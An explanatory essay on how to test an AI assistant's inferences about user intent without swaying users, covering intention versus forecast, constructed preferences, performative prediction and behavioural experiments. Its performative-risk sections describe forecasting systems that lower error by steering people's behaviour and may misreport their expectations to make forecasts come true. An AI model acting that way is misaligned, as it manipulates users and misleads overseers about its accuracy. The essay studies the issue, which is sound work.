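# Validating an AI System's Inferences About User Intent Without Influencing the User's Choices

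## What does it mean for an inference about someone's intention to be right?

Intent inference is the use of behaviour or context, without an instruction, to conclude what a person is trying to do or will choose. Online shops and music services have long done this in a narrow way, using clicks and purchases. Systems built on large language models now use far more information. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) turns screenshots, notifications, files and email into confidence-weighted statements about a user. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses taps, swipes and typing on a phone to infer the user's purpose, such as ordering a particular coffee. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) infers higher-level motives from chat logs and screen activity.

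The makers of these systems need to know whether the inferences are right. Waiting to see what the person does, as meteorologists do to check a weather forecast, can change what the person does. Unlike the weather, a person can notice a forecast, resent it, answer questions about it, or go along with it to save effort.

Suppose Ana receives an invitation on Monday to a meeting on Thursday afternoon. Her calendar assistant infers from her Friday report deadline that she will decline. "Ana will decline" could mean that she would rather not go, that she has decided not to go, or just that she will click "decline". Any of these can be true while the others are false.

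### Wanting, intending and forecasting

A preference ranks options, while an intention settles which one to pursue. Ana can want a free afternoon and also want to keep the organiser happy, without ever reconciling the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, in which even a person's strongest desire falls short of an intention because intending adds a commitment. The intention controls what the person does, and the person tends not to reconsider it and makes further plans around it. Once Ana intends to decline, she can promise the slot to someone else. It would be irrational for her to intend to attend as well, even though she could reasonably want both.

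Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 papers on interactive systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, and found that the systems almost never separate tentative preferences from committed intentions. A label like "intent: decline" could therefore refer to either, which leaves it unclear what would count as an error.

Intending also differs from forecasting, although "I am going to decline" has the same grammatical form as "it is going to rain". Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, distinguished them by the justification the speaker would give. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, explains this with a student who announces, "I am going to fail this exam." If the student's justification is a string of earlier failures, the remark was a forecast, and the justification is evidence. If the student wants to annoy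 their parents, the remark expressed an intention, and the justification is a reason for failing. If somebody asks Ana why she is going to decline, she will normally say that she needs the time for her report. It would be strange for her to answer that she has turned down four of the last five invitations like this one, though an outside observer would have to rely on that sort of evidence.

Intentions and predictions also differ in what needs correcting when they don't match what happens. *Intention* (Thompson, 1998) retells Anscombe's example of a man who fills his basket from a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper corrects the basket. Similarly, if Ana says she is going to decline and then taps "accept" by accident,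 the mistake is the tap, not her statement. An assistant that inferred she intended to decline is right, even though a prediction that she would tap "decline" is wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether intending to do something requires believing that you will do it. Many hold that it does, which would explain why "I intend to decline, but I might not" sounds odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an opposing case from Bratman, in which a person intends to post some bills on the way to work but, knowing how forgetful they are, does not believe they will. If the case holds, "Do you intend to decline?" and "Will you decline?" may have different honest answers, and a tester has to choose which one to ask.

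### What to check the inference against

A criterion is whatever a tester checks an inference against. For Ana, it could be what she does, what she says beforehand, what she says afterwards, or what an outside judge concludes.

Ana's action is the easiest to check, since the calendar already records it, and a forecast of only her click needs no other check. But an inference about her intention can be right even if she doesn't act on it. People form intentions that they never carry out, as Anscombe noted, because something prevents them or because they change their minds. The organiser may cancel before Ana replies, or her manager may ask her to come. A click can also match the inference with no intention behind it, as when she hits the wrong button.

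Even if Ana declined the meeting deliberately, her purpose may still be unclear. Anscombe describes a man pumping poisoned water into a house. He is moving his arm, working a pump, filling a tank and poisoning the household, all at once, and he may insist that he cared only about doing his job. Ana might have clicked to protect her afternoon, avoid a colleague or make a point about the number of meetings. If the assistant has concluded that she wants the time for her report, her click is consistent with that conclusion and several others.

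*HumanCOIN* (2026), a 12,500-hour dataset of people handling objects, starts from the same problem, that ordinary recordings capture "what happened, not what was decided". It adds eye movements, muscle activity and brain signals as proxies for the decision, but leaves open whether those signals reveal anything about intent beyond what ordinary observations already contain.

Asking Ana beforehand reveals decisions that never reach the calendar. For the real-world part of their dataset, Yan and colleagues had 90 phone users type a short description of their intention whenever the software detected a switch between apps. This works for an intention like ordering a coffee but less well for motives, which, as Zhao and colleagues point out, people often struggle to put into words even when asked. People also lie, or predict what they will do when the tester wanted to know what they had decided.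 The question itself may push Ana into making up her mind.

Asking Ana what she intended after she has chosen can't affect that choice, though it may influence her next one. But her answer is less reliable, because she now knows what she did and can supply an intention to fit. Speaks raises self-deception as a case in which people act intentionally and are wrong about why. Her account on Thursday is therefore weak evidence about whether she had decided by Monday, when the assistant made its inference.

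An outside judge, human or machine, can assess an inference about Ana's intention without contacting her, but the judge doesn't know her reasons. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025) describes an assistant that compares the activity on a user's screen with the user's stated aim. The assistant's instructions include an invented example of a mistake, in which the model marks a Slack chat with a colleague as a distraction from writing a research report, when the user may be asking the colleague for sources. A second judge with the same screen and no further context could easily make the same mistake. Agreement between a judge and an assistant that share the same evidence is therefore only weak evidence that the assistant has understood Ana's intention.

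### When there was no intention to find

All of these criteria assume that Ana had something in mind on Monday for the inference to be right about, but she may have glanced at the invitation and thought nothing. Ram and colleagues distinguish between systems designed on the assumption that the user has an unexpressed answer and those designed on the assumption that the user will form an answer during the interaction. This distinction matters for testing because in the second case there is no earlier answer to recover.

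Research on constructed preferences gives reason to think that the second case is common. The best-known demonstration, which Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews, took place on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers saw two bets:

- 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 in 12 of losing 24
- 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 in 12 of losing 5

Gamblers were offered two bets, a safer one and a long shot, each worth 9 chips on average. When they had to pick one, they split about evenly. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and 87% of those who had picked the safer bet put the higher price on the long shot. People seem to focus on the odds when choosing and on the size of the prize when pricing. Economists who suspected an artefact tried for years to eliminate this reversal with stronger incentives and tighter controls, but it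 persisted until they tested it in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Outside such conditions, it is hard to say which bet these gamblers "really" preferred, because the answer depends on how the question is asked.

People shopping with an AI agent can also lack a preference until they get help forming one. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) put 25 people through a simulated search for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, participants could state a preference or ask for help first. None of them stated all ten preferences without help. Participants went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking to see examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. The study counted any non-empty written answer as a preference, which probably inflates these figures, because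 people will fill in a box to be cooperative. Still, if an agent had claimed before the session to have inferred the participants' views on fabric, many of them would not yet have had a view to infer.

Preferences that people form for one decision may also fade after it. Simon et al. (2008) found that the shifts in preference that accompany a decision had receded after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. If Ana were interviewed the following week, she might have different preferences from those she had when she declined.

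People can still have some settled preferences. Slovic applies the constructive view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. The twentieth invitation to the same weekly meeting is not that kind of option. *Preference construction and preference stability* argues that preferences can be stable even if they are constructed. Ana could work out her answer afresh every week from the same workload and dislikes, and reach the same answer each time. She would then be easy to predict even though she had not formed an intention in advance.

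*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's ratings of answers. It lists signs that a person's response reflects a genuine preference: the response holds steady over time and across equivalent wordings, fits the person's related attitudes, and predicts their actual choices. These checks are sensible, but most of them require asking the person the question more than once, and each time the person may further construct the preference being tested.

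If Ana had not decided by Monday, "she intends to decline" was false then, whatever she did later. "She will decline" could still have been a good forecast of what she would do if the assistant and its testers did not influence her, which is harder to ensure than it looks.

### How a test reaches the person

A test can influence Ana's choice by five routes, and one test may open several of them.

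- **She knows that a system is predicting her.** She may try to look consistent, or try to be unpredictable, without ever seeing a prediction. A change in behaviour that comes from observation, prediction or measurement alone is *reactivity*.
- **Someone asks her.** If she had given the meeting no thought, she gives it some now. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accordingly treats elicitation as an intervention in how preferences form.
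- **She sees the inference.** A line appears beside the invitation: "You will probably decline."
- **The system acts on it.** The assistant drafts a polite refusal, say, so that declining takes one tap and attending means deleting the draft. This and the displayed message are both *exposure*: the inference has reached her, in words or through its effects.
- **Her reaction trains the next version.** She sends the draft because it was there, the system logs another decline, and next month it predicts declines with more confidence.

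The draft could influence Ana even if she isn't gullible. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, argue that people often build preferences from cues in their situation, and that this is reasonable because the cues carry information. In one experiment they review, participants who heard that policymakers had made organ donation the default were more likely to infer that the policymakers thought donating was a good idea. Ana may likewise infer from a ready-made refusal that refusing is acceptable. Even if that inference is reasonable, the tester still cannot see what she would have done without the draft.

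Tests can be usefully sorted with two terms from engineering. In *open-loop* testing, nothing returns to the person. For example, the assistant writes "Ana will decline" to a log on Monday without showing her anything, and after she has replied, a tester compares the log with her calendar. In *closed-loop* testing, something does return to the person, whether a question, a message, a draft or a retrained model. An open-loop test removes most of the ways the test could influence Ana, but she may still know that the log exists, particularly if she had to consent to it. And if the assistant's drafts have shaped how she handles invitations over the past year, a week without them does not undo that influence.

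The finished assistant will draft, remind and rearrange rather than only keep a log, so its makers also need to know how accurate its inferences are once Ana can respond to them. Only a closed-loop test measures that, but its result is ambiguous. If the assistant shows Ana "You will probably decline" and she declines, the record looks the same whether the assistant had read her correctly or the message had swayed her.

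## How much accuracy can a prediction gain or lose by being seen?

Suppose 1,000 people use Ana's assistant, and each has one invitation to answer. The assistant predicts "accept" or "decline" for each person. The silent accuracy, *a*, is the share of predictions that match what people do when the assistant records its predictions without showing them.

Now suppose that the assistant displays the predictions. A share *s* of the users simply do whatever the display predicts, and the rest do what they would have done anyway. The prediction is always right for the followers and right at the old rate for everyone else, so the shown accuracy is

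$$s + (1-s)a.$$

A coin flip has a silent accuracy of 50%. If 300 of 1,000 users follow the displayed prediction, the coin is right for all 300 and for half of the other 700, which raises its accuracy to 65%. An assistant with a silent accuracy of 70% is right for the same 300 and for 490 of the others, which raises its accuracy to 79%. The coin gains 15 points and the assistant only 9, because a follower raises the score only where the prediction would otherwise have been wrong. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 14, so a bad predictor looks closer to a good one than it is. Real users can produce this kind of gain. In one experiment, AI predictions became more accurate even though they were fixed, which means that people's choices had moved toward them.

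Other users may do the opposite of what they read. If their share is *c*, the shown accuracy becomes

$$s + (1-s-c)a.$$

With no followers and 30% contrarians, the 70% assistant is wrong about all 300 contrarians and right about 490 of the others. Its accuracy falls to 49%, about the same as predicting by coin flip when people ignore the predictions. When a population contains both followers and contrarians, displaying the predictions leaves accuracy unchanged if *a* equals *s*/(*s* + *c*). With equal numbers of each, this value is 50%, so displaying the predictions lowers the accuracy of any predictor that would otherwise be right more than half the time.

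These formulas assume that users are as likely to follow a wrong prediction as a right one, which is probably false. People with firm plans are likely to be easier to predict and harder to sway than undecided people. Suppose again that the 70% assistant has 300 followers among its 1,000 users. If 180 of those followers are among the 300 people it would have got wrong, its shown accuracy is 88%. If only 30 are, its shown accuracy is 73%.

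Even if the assumption holds, shown accuracy alone cannot reveal silent accuracy. All of these populations produce a score of about 79%:

| Silent accuracy | Followers | Contrarians | Shown accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 0% | 79% |
| 58% | 50% | 0% | 79% |
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 79% |
| 79% | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| 90% | 0% | 12% | 79% |

The top row describes a predictor much worse than a coin flip, and the bottom row describes a very good one. Testing a million people instead of a thousand would make the 79% more precise but wouldn't narrow the possibilities, because any silent accuracy from 0% to 100% fits when *s* and *c* are both unknown. A tester has to withhold some predictions to recover *a* and *s*.

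### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described, so economists could not forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys what came of his argument and uses "performative" for a prediction that influences its own target.

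A prediction that influences people can become more or less accurate as a result. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it, and the prediction is self-fulfilling. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives a self-defeating case, in which a navigation app recommends a small country road to drivers leaving a concert and so many take it that it is no longer the fastest route. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes both kinds in medicine. Models that predict a patient's death may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and models that predict a return to hospital may lead to follow-up care that prevents it.

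Grunberg and Modigliani answered Morgenstern in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election forecasts the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which does not affect events, from a public one, which may. They asked whether a public prediction could change what people do and still come true.

Suppose the assistant displays a percentage instead of a bare "decline", and that Ana's chance of declining depends on the percentage she reads. If the display gives a probability *p*, her chance of declining is

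$$R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.$$

She declines 74% of the time after reading a forecast of 90% and 26% of the time after reading 10%, so the first forecast is too high and the second is too low. A forecast *p* is accurate only if *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5. Mathematicians call this a fixed point because putting 0.5 into the formula returns 0.5.

The formula does not include Ana's chance of declining when she sees no forecast. Suppose that chance is 30%, and that seeing any percentage makes her think harder about saying no. A private forecast of 30% is then correct, but showing it to her raises her chance of declining to 38% and makes the forecast wrong. If she is shown 50% instead, her chance of declining becomes 50%. A tester comparing the 50% forecasts with Ana's calendar would find them exactly right, although they are 20 points above her chance of declining without a forecast.

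Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that at least one forecast will come true whenever *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in behaviour. For a single probability, the outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so a continuous curve of outcomes against forecasts must meet the line where the two are equal at some forecast from 0 to 1. The proof for several quantities at once requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea to more dimensions.

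The proof shows that such a forecast exists but gives no practical way to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a forecaster following Grunberg and Modigliani would have to know the whole of *R*, including how much people believe the forecast. There may also be more than one fixed point. If Ana's chance of declining always equalled the number she read, every forecast would be accurate, even one from a random-number generator.

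Critics have also objected to the assumption of continuity. In a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education*, Barrow, of the University of Sussex, wrote that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". This is a good objection when the prediction is simply "you will decline", since there is nothing halfway between declining and accepting. It is weaker when the prediction is given in percentages, which can vary continuously. The essay *Fixed points and free will* considers a person who reads the probabilities of their own possible actions and then acts at random according to new probabilities. If the new probabilities depend continuously on the ones they read, at least one forecast will still be correct after the person reads it. The essay concedes that this result rests entirely on the continuity assumption.

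Mathematics cannot settle whether people's reactions are continuous, because that is a question about people. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, a philosophical reply to Simon, similarly argues that the burden of his proof is not really mathematical. Even in economics the result has limits. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even for well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

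### The user who always contradicts

Suppose Ana dislikes being predicted and always does the opposite of what the display predicts. If it reads "decline", she accepts, and vice versa, so any prediction she sees will be wrong.

Switching to percentages doesn't help if she treats any forecast above 50% as a prediction that she will decline and any other forecast as a prediction that she will accept. Her chance of declining is then 100% for forecasts up to and including 50% and drops to 0% above that, so no forecast matches it.

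The jump removes the fixed point. If Ana's chance of declining instead fell gradually as the forecast *p* rose, so that it was always 1 − *p*, a forecast of 50% would match her actual chance of declining.

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a machine that behaves like the strict contrarian. It is a box wired to flash a green light when someone enters the prediction "red", and a red light when someone enters "green". The box is easy to build and involves no randomness, yet a predictor who has to reveal the prediction to it will always be wrong, however much information and computing power they have. The puzzle goes back to a 1965 paper by the philosopher Michael Scriven.

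An observer who knows how the box works and sees the prediction going in can privately write down the right colour every time. Similarly, a colleague who can see the display and knows that Ana contradicts it can always tell what she will do. The assistant's shown accuracy would be 0% even if its engineers understood her perfectly.

Few users are likely to be this consistent, but an assistant can create jumps of its own by acting only when a forecast passes some threshold. Suppose the assistant drafts a refusal whenever its forecast reaches 80%, and that Ana declines 70% of the time without a draft and 95% of the time with one. Forecasts of 70% and 95% would then both be accurate, because the first produces no draft and the second produces one. The assistant could make either forecast for years without its records showing a problem.

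Now suppose that a forecast of 80% or more triggers a reminder that the organiser is counting on her, and that the reminder cuts her chance of declining from 90% to 60%. No forecast can then be accurate, because any forecast below 80% is too low and any forecast of 80% or above is too high.

Thresholds like these already exist outside calendars. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. They cite evidence from Wisconsin that students' actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

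### When the system retrains on the reactions

So far the forecast has been a single number. Real systems use a model that makes many forecasts, and their makers regularly retrain it on what users did. Ordinary machine-learning theory assumes that the model does not affect the source of this data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption and set out the framework that most later work uses.

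Let *θ* stand for a model's settings and *z* for one case, such as an invitation together with Ana's reply. The *distribution map* assigns to each *θ* a distribution *D*(*θ*), which describes the cases that arise once people are using that model. Let ℓ(*z*; *θ*) be the model's loss, a measure of its error on case *z*. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

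$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The settings appear twice in this formula because they affect both the forecasts and the behaviour being forecast. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model *θ*<sub>PS</sub> is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that it produced itself:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

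A tester checks stability by comparing rival models on the data that the current model produced. Checking optimality requires judging each rival on the data that would arise if people used it instead.

The two can come apart badly. Take Ana's reaction *R*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p* again, and score each forecast by its squared error, counting "declines" as 1 and "accepts" as 0. The performative risk works out as

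$$PR(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p - 0.2p^2.$$

The stable forecast is 50%, since only that forecast comes true, but its risk of 0.25 is the highest of any forecast. Forecasts of 100% and 0% each have a risk of only 0.20. Neither is calibrated, because Ana declines 80% of the time after reading 100% and 20% of the time after reading 0%. Their risk is lower because each pushes her towards behaviour that is easier to forecast.

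Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic proved more generally in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that the only stable model can be the one with the highest performative risk, and that its risk can exceed the best model's by any amount. This can happen even when retraining reliably leads to the stable model.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide any improvement in performative risk into learning, which means fitting current behaviour better, and steering, which means moving behaviour to where it is easier to fit. Suppose the assistant currently displays 50% and its makers consider displaying 100%. On Ana's current behaviour, the new forecast would have an error of 0.50 instead of 0.25. Once she reacts to it, the error falls by 0.30 to 0.20, so the overall improvement from 0.25 to 0.20 comes entirely from steering.

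An AI system can have an incentive to steer events even if its makers reward it only for accuracy. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* considers a system that maximises a strictly proper scoring rule, which normally gives an honest forecast the highest expected score. When its forecasts influence events, such a system may misreport what it expects, even if it could make an honest forecast that would come true.

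Retraining does not look for the optimal model. It repeatedly finds the best fit to the data from the previous version:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

If the assistant first displays a 90% chance that Ana will decline, she declines 74% of the time, so its next version displays 74%. The following versions display 64%, 59% and 55%, each closing two fifths of the remaining gap to 50%, where the forecast settles.

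Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here *ε* is the sensitivity of the distribution map, the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's settings. The shift is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. The number *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point (its strong convexity), and *β* measures how strongly a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. For a single forecast scored by squared error, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the condition is that Ana's chance of declining must move by less than one point for each point of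 change in the forecast. In the example it moves by 0.6 points.

If people react more strongly than that, retraining can drive the forecasts to an extreme. Suppose Ana's chance of declining is 1.5*p* − 0.25, limited to between 0 and 1. A forecast of 50% would be accurate, but an assistant that starts at 60% sees her decline 65% of the time, and its later versions display 65%, 73%, 84% and finally 100%. If it had started at 40%, it would have ended at 0%. In both cases its final records would show a perfectly predictable user, but she would always decline in the first case and never decline in the second.

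Retraining never settles with a strict contrarian. Farina and Perdomo recall an example from the 2020 paper with the same structure as Ana's rule of always contradicting the display. Each new version learns the behaviour that the last one provoked, so the forecasts keep alternating between 0 and 1. Farina and Perdomo show that a system can avoid this by training on its whole history and then choosing at random among its past versions. In this example, almost all of those versions end up forecasting close to 50%. Their general theorem holds however people react, and it covers every "no-regret" learning method, meaning any method whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight.

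The original convergence condition is looser if some of the data does not react to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) finds that if at least half of the data never reacts, retraining can still converge when the rest is twice as sensitive as the original condition allows. But there are reasons to doubt that users of an assistant would meet even a looser condition. Jessica Hullman, in the blog post *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, suggests that a small update to a model might clash so noticeably with a user's expectations that the user stops trusting it. A small change to the model would then cause a large change in behaviour. The basic framework also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever its makers deploy it. That is doubtful for Ana, whose habits may already reflect a year of ready-made refusals.

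### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration is a natural requirement for an assistant that attaches confidence levels to its inferences. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can get as close to calibration as desired, however people react to the forecasts. He also considers multicalibration, which requires the forecasts to match the outcomes within many groups of cases as well as overall.

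The proof relies on algorithms that make forecasts one at a time and learn from each result. Some of these algorithms stay calibrated in the long run against any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent, such as a contrarian user, who sees each forecast first. After *n* rounds, the forecaster keeps all *n* forecasting rules the algorithm has produced and picks one at random for each new decision. The remaining miscalibration shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes about four times as many observed decisions.

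Randomising can help even against someone who contradicts every forecast, because she can react only to the number she sees, not to how it was chosen. Suppose the assistant shows Ana, the strict contrarian, either a 50% or a 50.1% chance that she will decline, picking between them at random with equal probability. She declines whenever she reads 50% and accepts whenever she reads 50.1%. Over many invitations, she declines half the time, and the average forecast is 50.05%.

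A tester who separated the two forecasts would notice that Ana always declined after one and never after the other. For this reason, Perdomo's guarantees for specific algorithms cover only checks that are continuous in the forecast, meaning they treat nearly identical forecasts nearly alike. The restriction is reasonable, since few testers would put 50% and 50.1% in separate groups, but it allows the forecaster to pass while missing a very simple pattern in Ana's behavior.

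Perdomo then shows that such calibration may be of little use. In his example, a forecast of 50% or less makes the true probability one percentage point higher than the forecast, and a forecast above 50% makes it one point lower, so no single forecast matches the true probability. A forecaster who randomises between 50% and a number barely above it is calibrated, but its squared error is about 0.25, the same as that of someone who knows nothing and always says 50%. If the forecaster had always said 100%, the event would have happened 99% of the time and the squared error would have been 0.01.

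The much lower error would not show any insight either. If Ana were the person in the example, she would decline 99 of 100 invitations if the assistant always displayed a 100% chance of her declining, and accept 99 of 100 if it always displayed 0%. Both predictions would be almost always right, yet they would give opposite accounts of what she tends to do.

Calibration in use can mislead even when the forecasts contain real information about the person. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their 2020 framework with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on a known feature and partly on the forecast. In Ana's case, suppose that without a forecast she would decline 60% of invitations in weeks when she has a deadline and 40% in other weeks, and that each point a displayed forecast is above or below 50% raises or lowers her chance of declining by 0.3 points. The stable assistant then displays about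 64.3% in deadline weeks and 35.7% in other weeks, and she declines at those rates. The forecasts correctly reflect that deadlines matter to her, but they show a difference of 28.6 points between the two kinds of week, when it would be 20 without the display. The assistant's makers could not detect this exaggeration by checking calibration, because the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

Further analysis of the same records would not show what Ana would have done with the display off either, because it was always on when they were collected. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that data collected under one model does not, in general, show how another would perform after people had reacted to it. This applies here because an assistant that displays nothing counts as a different model.

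## Do people choose differently when they know a system is predicting or learning from them?

Ana may reply differently if she knows that the assistant predicts her replies or learns from them, even if she never sees a forecast. People changed their behavior in this way in experiments with money games, music and job applications. Some tried to work out what the system had predicted, some tried to teach it, and some tried to impress it. A tester needs to know which of these is happening, because they cause different errors.

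### Guessing what the system has predicted

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, turned a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's problem into an experiment with real money. A participant sees two boxes, A and B, and can take both or only Box B. An AI system has supposedly already predicted the choice. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The participant knows these rules but not the prediction, and knows that the contents can no longer change.

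In this experiment, taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B, which is called one-boxing. But a participant who believes the AI is good at predicting people might reason, "If I take only Box B, the AI probably predicted that, so the $3 will be there." Philosophers call this evidential reasoning, because the person treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted.

The four studies had 1,305 participants. In the first, which had 200, 41% of people one-boxed when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when they thought a random wheel had determined what was in Box B. In the second, which had 601, 15.3% one-boxed when they thought the contents were random. This rose to 45.0% among people who thought an AI had predicted their choice but had no contact with it, and 42.0% among those who first chatted with a bot that asked about their attitudes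 to risk and ended by claiming to know what they would do. The chat made no significant difference, so simply calling the predictor an "AI" seems to have been enough to increase one-boxing.

Pooling the two studies, Naito and Shirado found that the AI framing multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The odds ratio was about 2.0 in the first study and 4.3 in the second. One-boxing under the AI framing was about equally common in both studies, so most of the difference between the two ratios came from the random groups. The effect is clearly large, but a tester could not use 3.39 as a fixed correction for other results.

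Across the AI groups in these two studies, 42.9% of people gave up the dollar by taking only Box B. Compared with everyone taking both boxes, this would have lowered the groups' total earnings by 10.7% if Box B had always been full and by 42.9% if it had always been empty.

None of the studies used a real predictor, so the effect came entirely from what people believed about the AI. On average, participants in the second study guessed that it would match their choice 62 or 63 times in 100, although they had no information about its accuracy. That is too low to justify one-boxing even by evidential reasoning. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff only when

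$$3p > 1 + 3(1-p),$$

which requires *p* to be above two thirds. One-boxers also did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than two-boxers did. Naito and Shirado suggest that people differ in how closely they connect the choice they make with the one they expected to make, but they could not measure this for individuals. Some participants gave quite different explanations. One assumed that the AI had marked them as risk-averse and one-boxed to do the opposite of what it expected. It is therefore clearer that people changed their choices than why they did.

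People may react to human predictors in the same way. In the third study, 303 people read about three imagined decisions. In one, an employer has already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they will interview elsewhere, and they must now choose whether to accept another company's interview. Across all three decisions, people gave up the sure benefit, such as the other company's interview, in 10.6% of cases with no prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's. Replacing the AI with a human expert would therefore not solve the tester's problem.

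This could bias a validation study. Suppose a program in the second study had silently predicted that everyone would take both boxes. It would have been correct for 85% of the people in the random groups but only 55% to 58% of those in the AI groups. A program that predicted one-boxing for everyone would have improved from 15% to between 42% and 45%. The accuracy of silent predictions among people who know about the predictor can therefore be lower or higher than among people who don't, depending on whether the knowledge moves them away from the predicted choice or towards it.

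This bias is probably smaller for a calendar assistant, because Ana loses nothing if the assistant has privately predicted that she will decline. The bias could be serious when a prediction determines what someone gets. In another of the imagined decisions, a phone company offers a cheaper plan to customers it predicts will use little data. Some customers might turn down a free data coupon to fit that prediction, even though the company has already made its decision.

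### Teaching the system

Ana might also decline a meeting she could attend because she wants the assistant to learn that she keeps Thursdays for writing. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied this kind of teaching with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. The researchers told some participants that their responses would train an AI to make proposals. In five experiments, people changed their choices to teach the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training.

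An earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), reports two experiments of this kind. Participants accepted or rejected 24 proposals for splitting $10, in which their own share ranged from $1 to $6. In the first experiment, people who expected to face the AI they were training in a later session rejected offers of $3 or less more often than a control group did. They may have done so because a fairer AI would later offer them more. The second experiment therefore included a group who knew that only other people would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the people who were training it for themselves.

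This generosity cost participants little money, since their bonus was 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round and turning down a $3 offer lost them at most 15 cents. In every round, the people training the AI saw a picture of a webcam with a caption saying that the AI would learn from the offer, while the control group saw neither. Because a webcam also suggests that someone is watching, some participants may have been trying to look principled.

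In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool explains that the researchers did not ask participants why they acted as they did, and that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Later evidence supports this interpretation. In three experiments reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), people trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session. Participants who would be making those proposals had a selfish reason to teach the AI to accept low offers, but people still rejected unfair ones. They seem to have relied more on their intuitions about fairness than on calculating how the training would benefit them.

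Users of recommendation systems have a more obvious reason to teach the system, since their behaviour affects what it recommends to them later. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, recruited 750 people to use a music player that the researchers had built, and analysed the behaviour of 657 of them. They promised half of the participants personalised recommendations at the end and told the other half that the study was about the general population's musical taste. After a warm-up session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to listening time, and gave the rest no information. The player actually chose all the songs in these sessions at random, so differences between the groups could not have come from the music.

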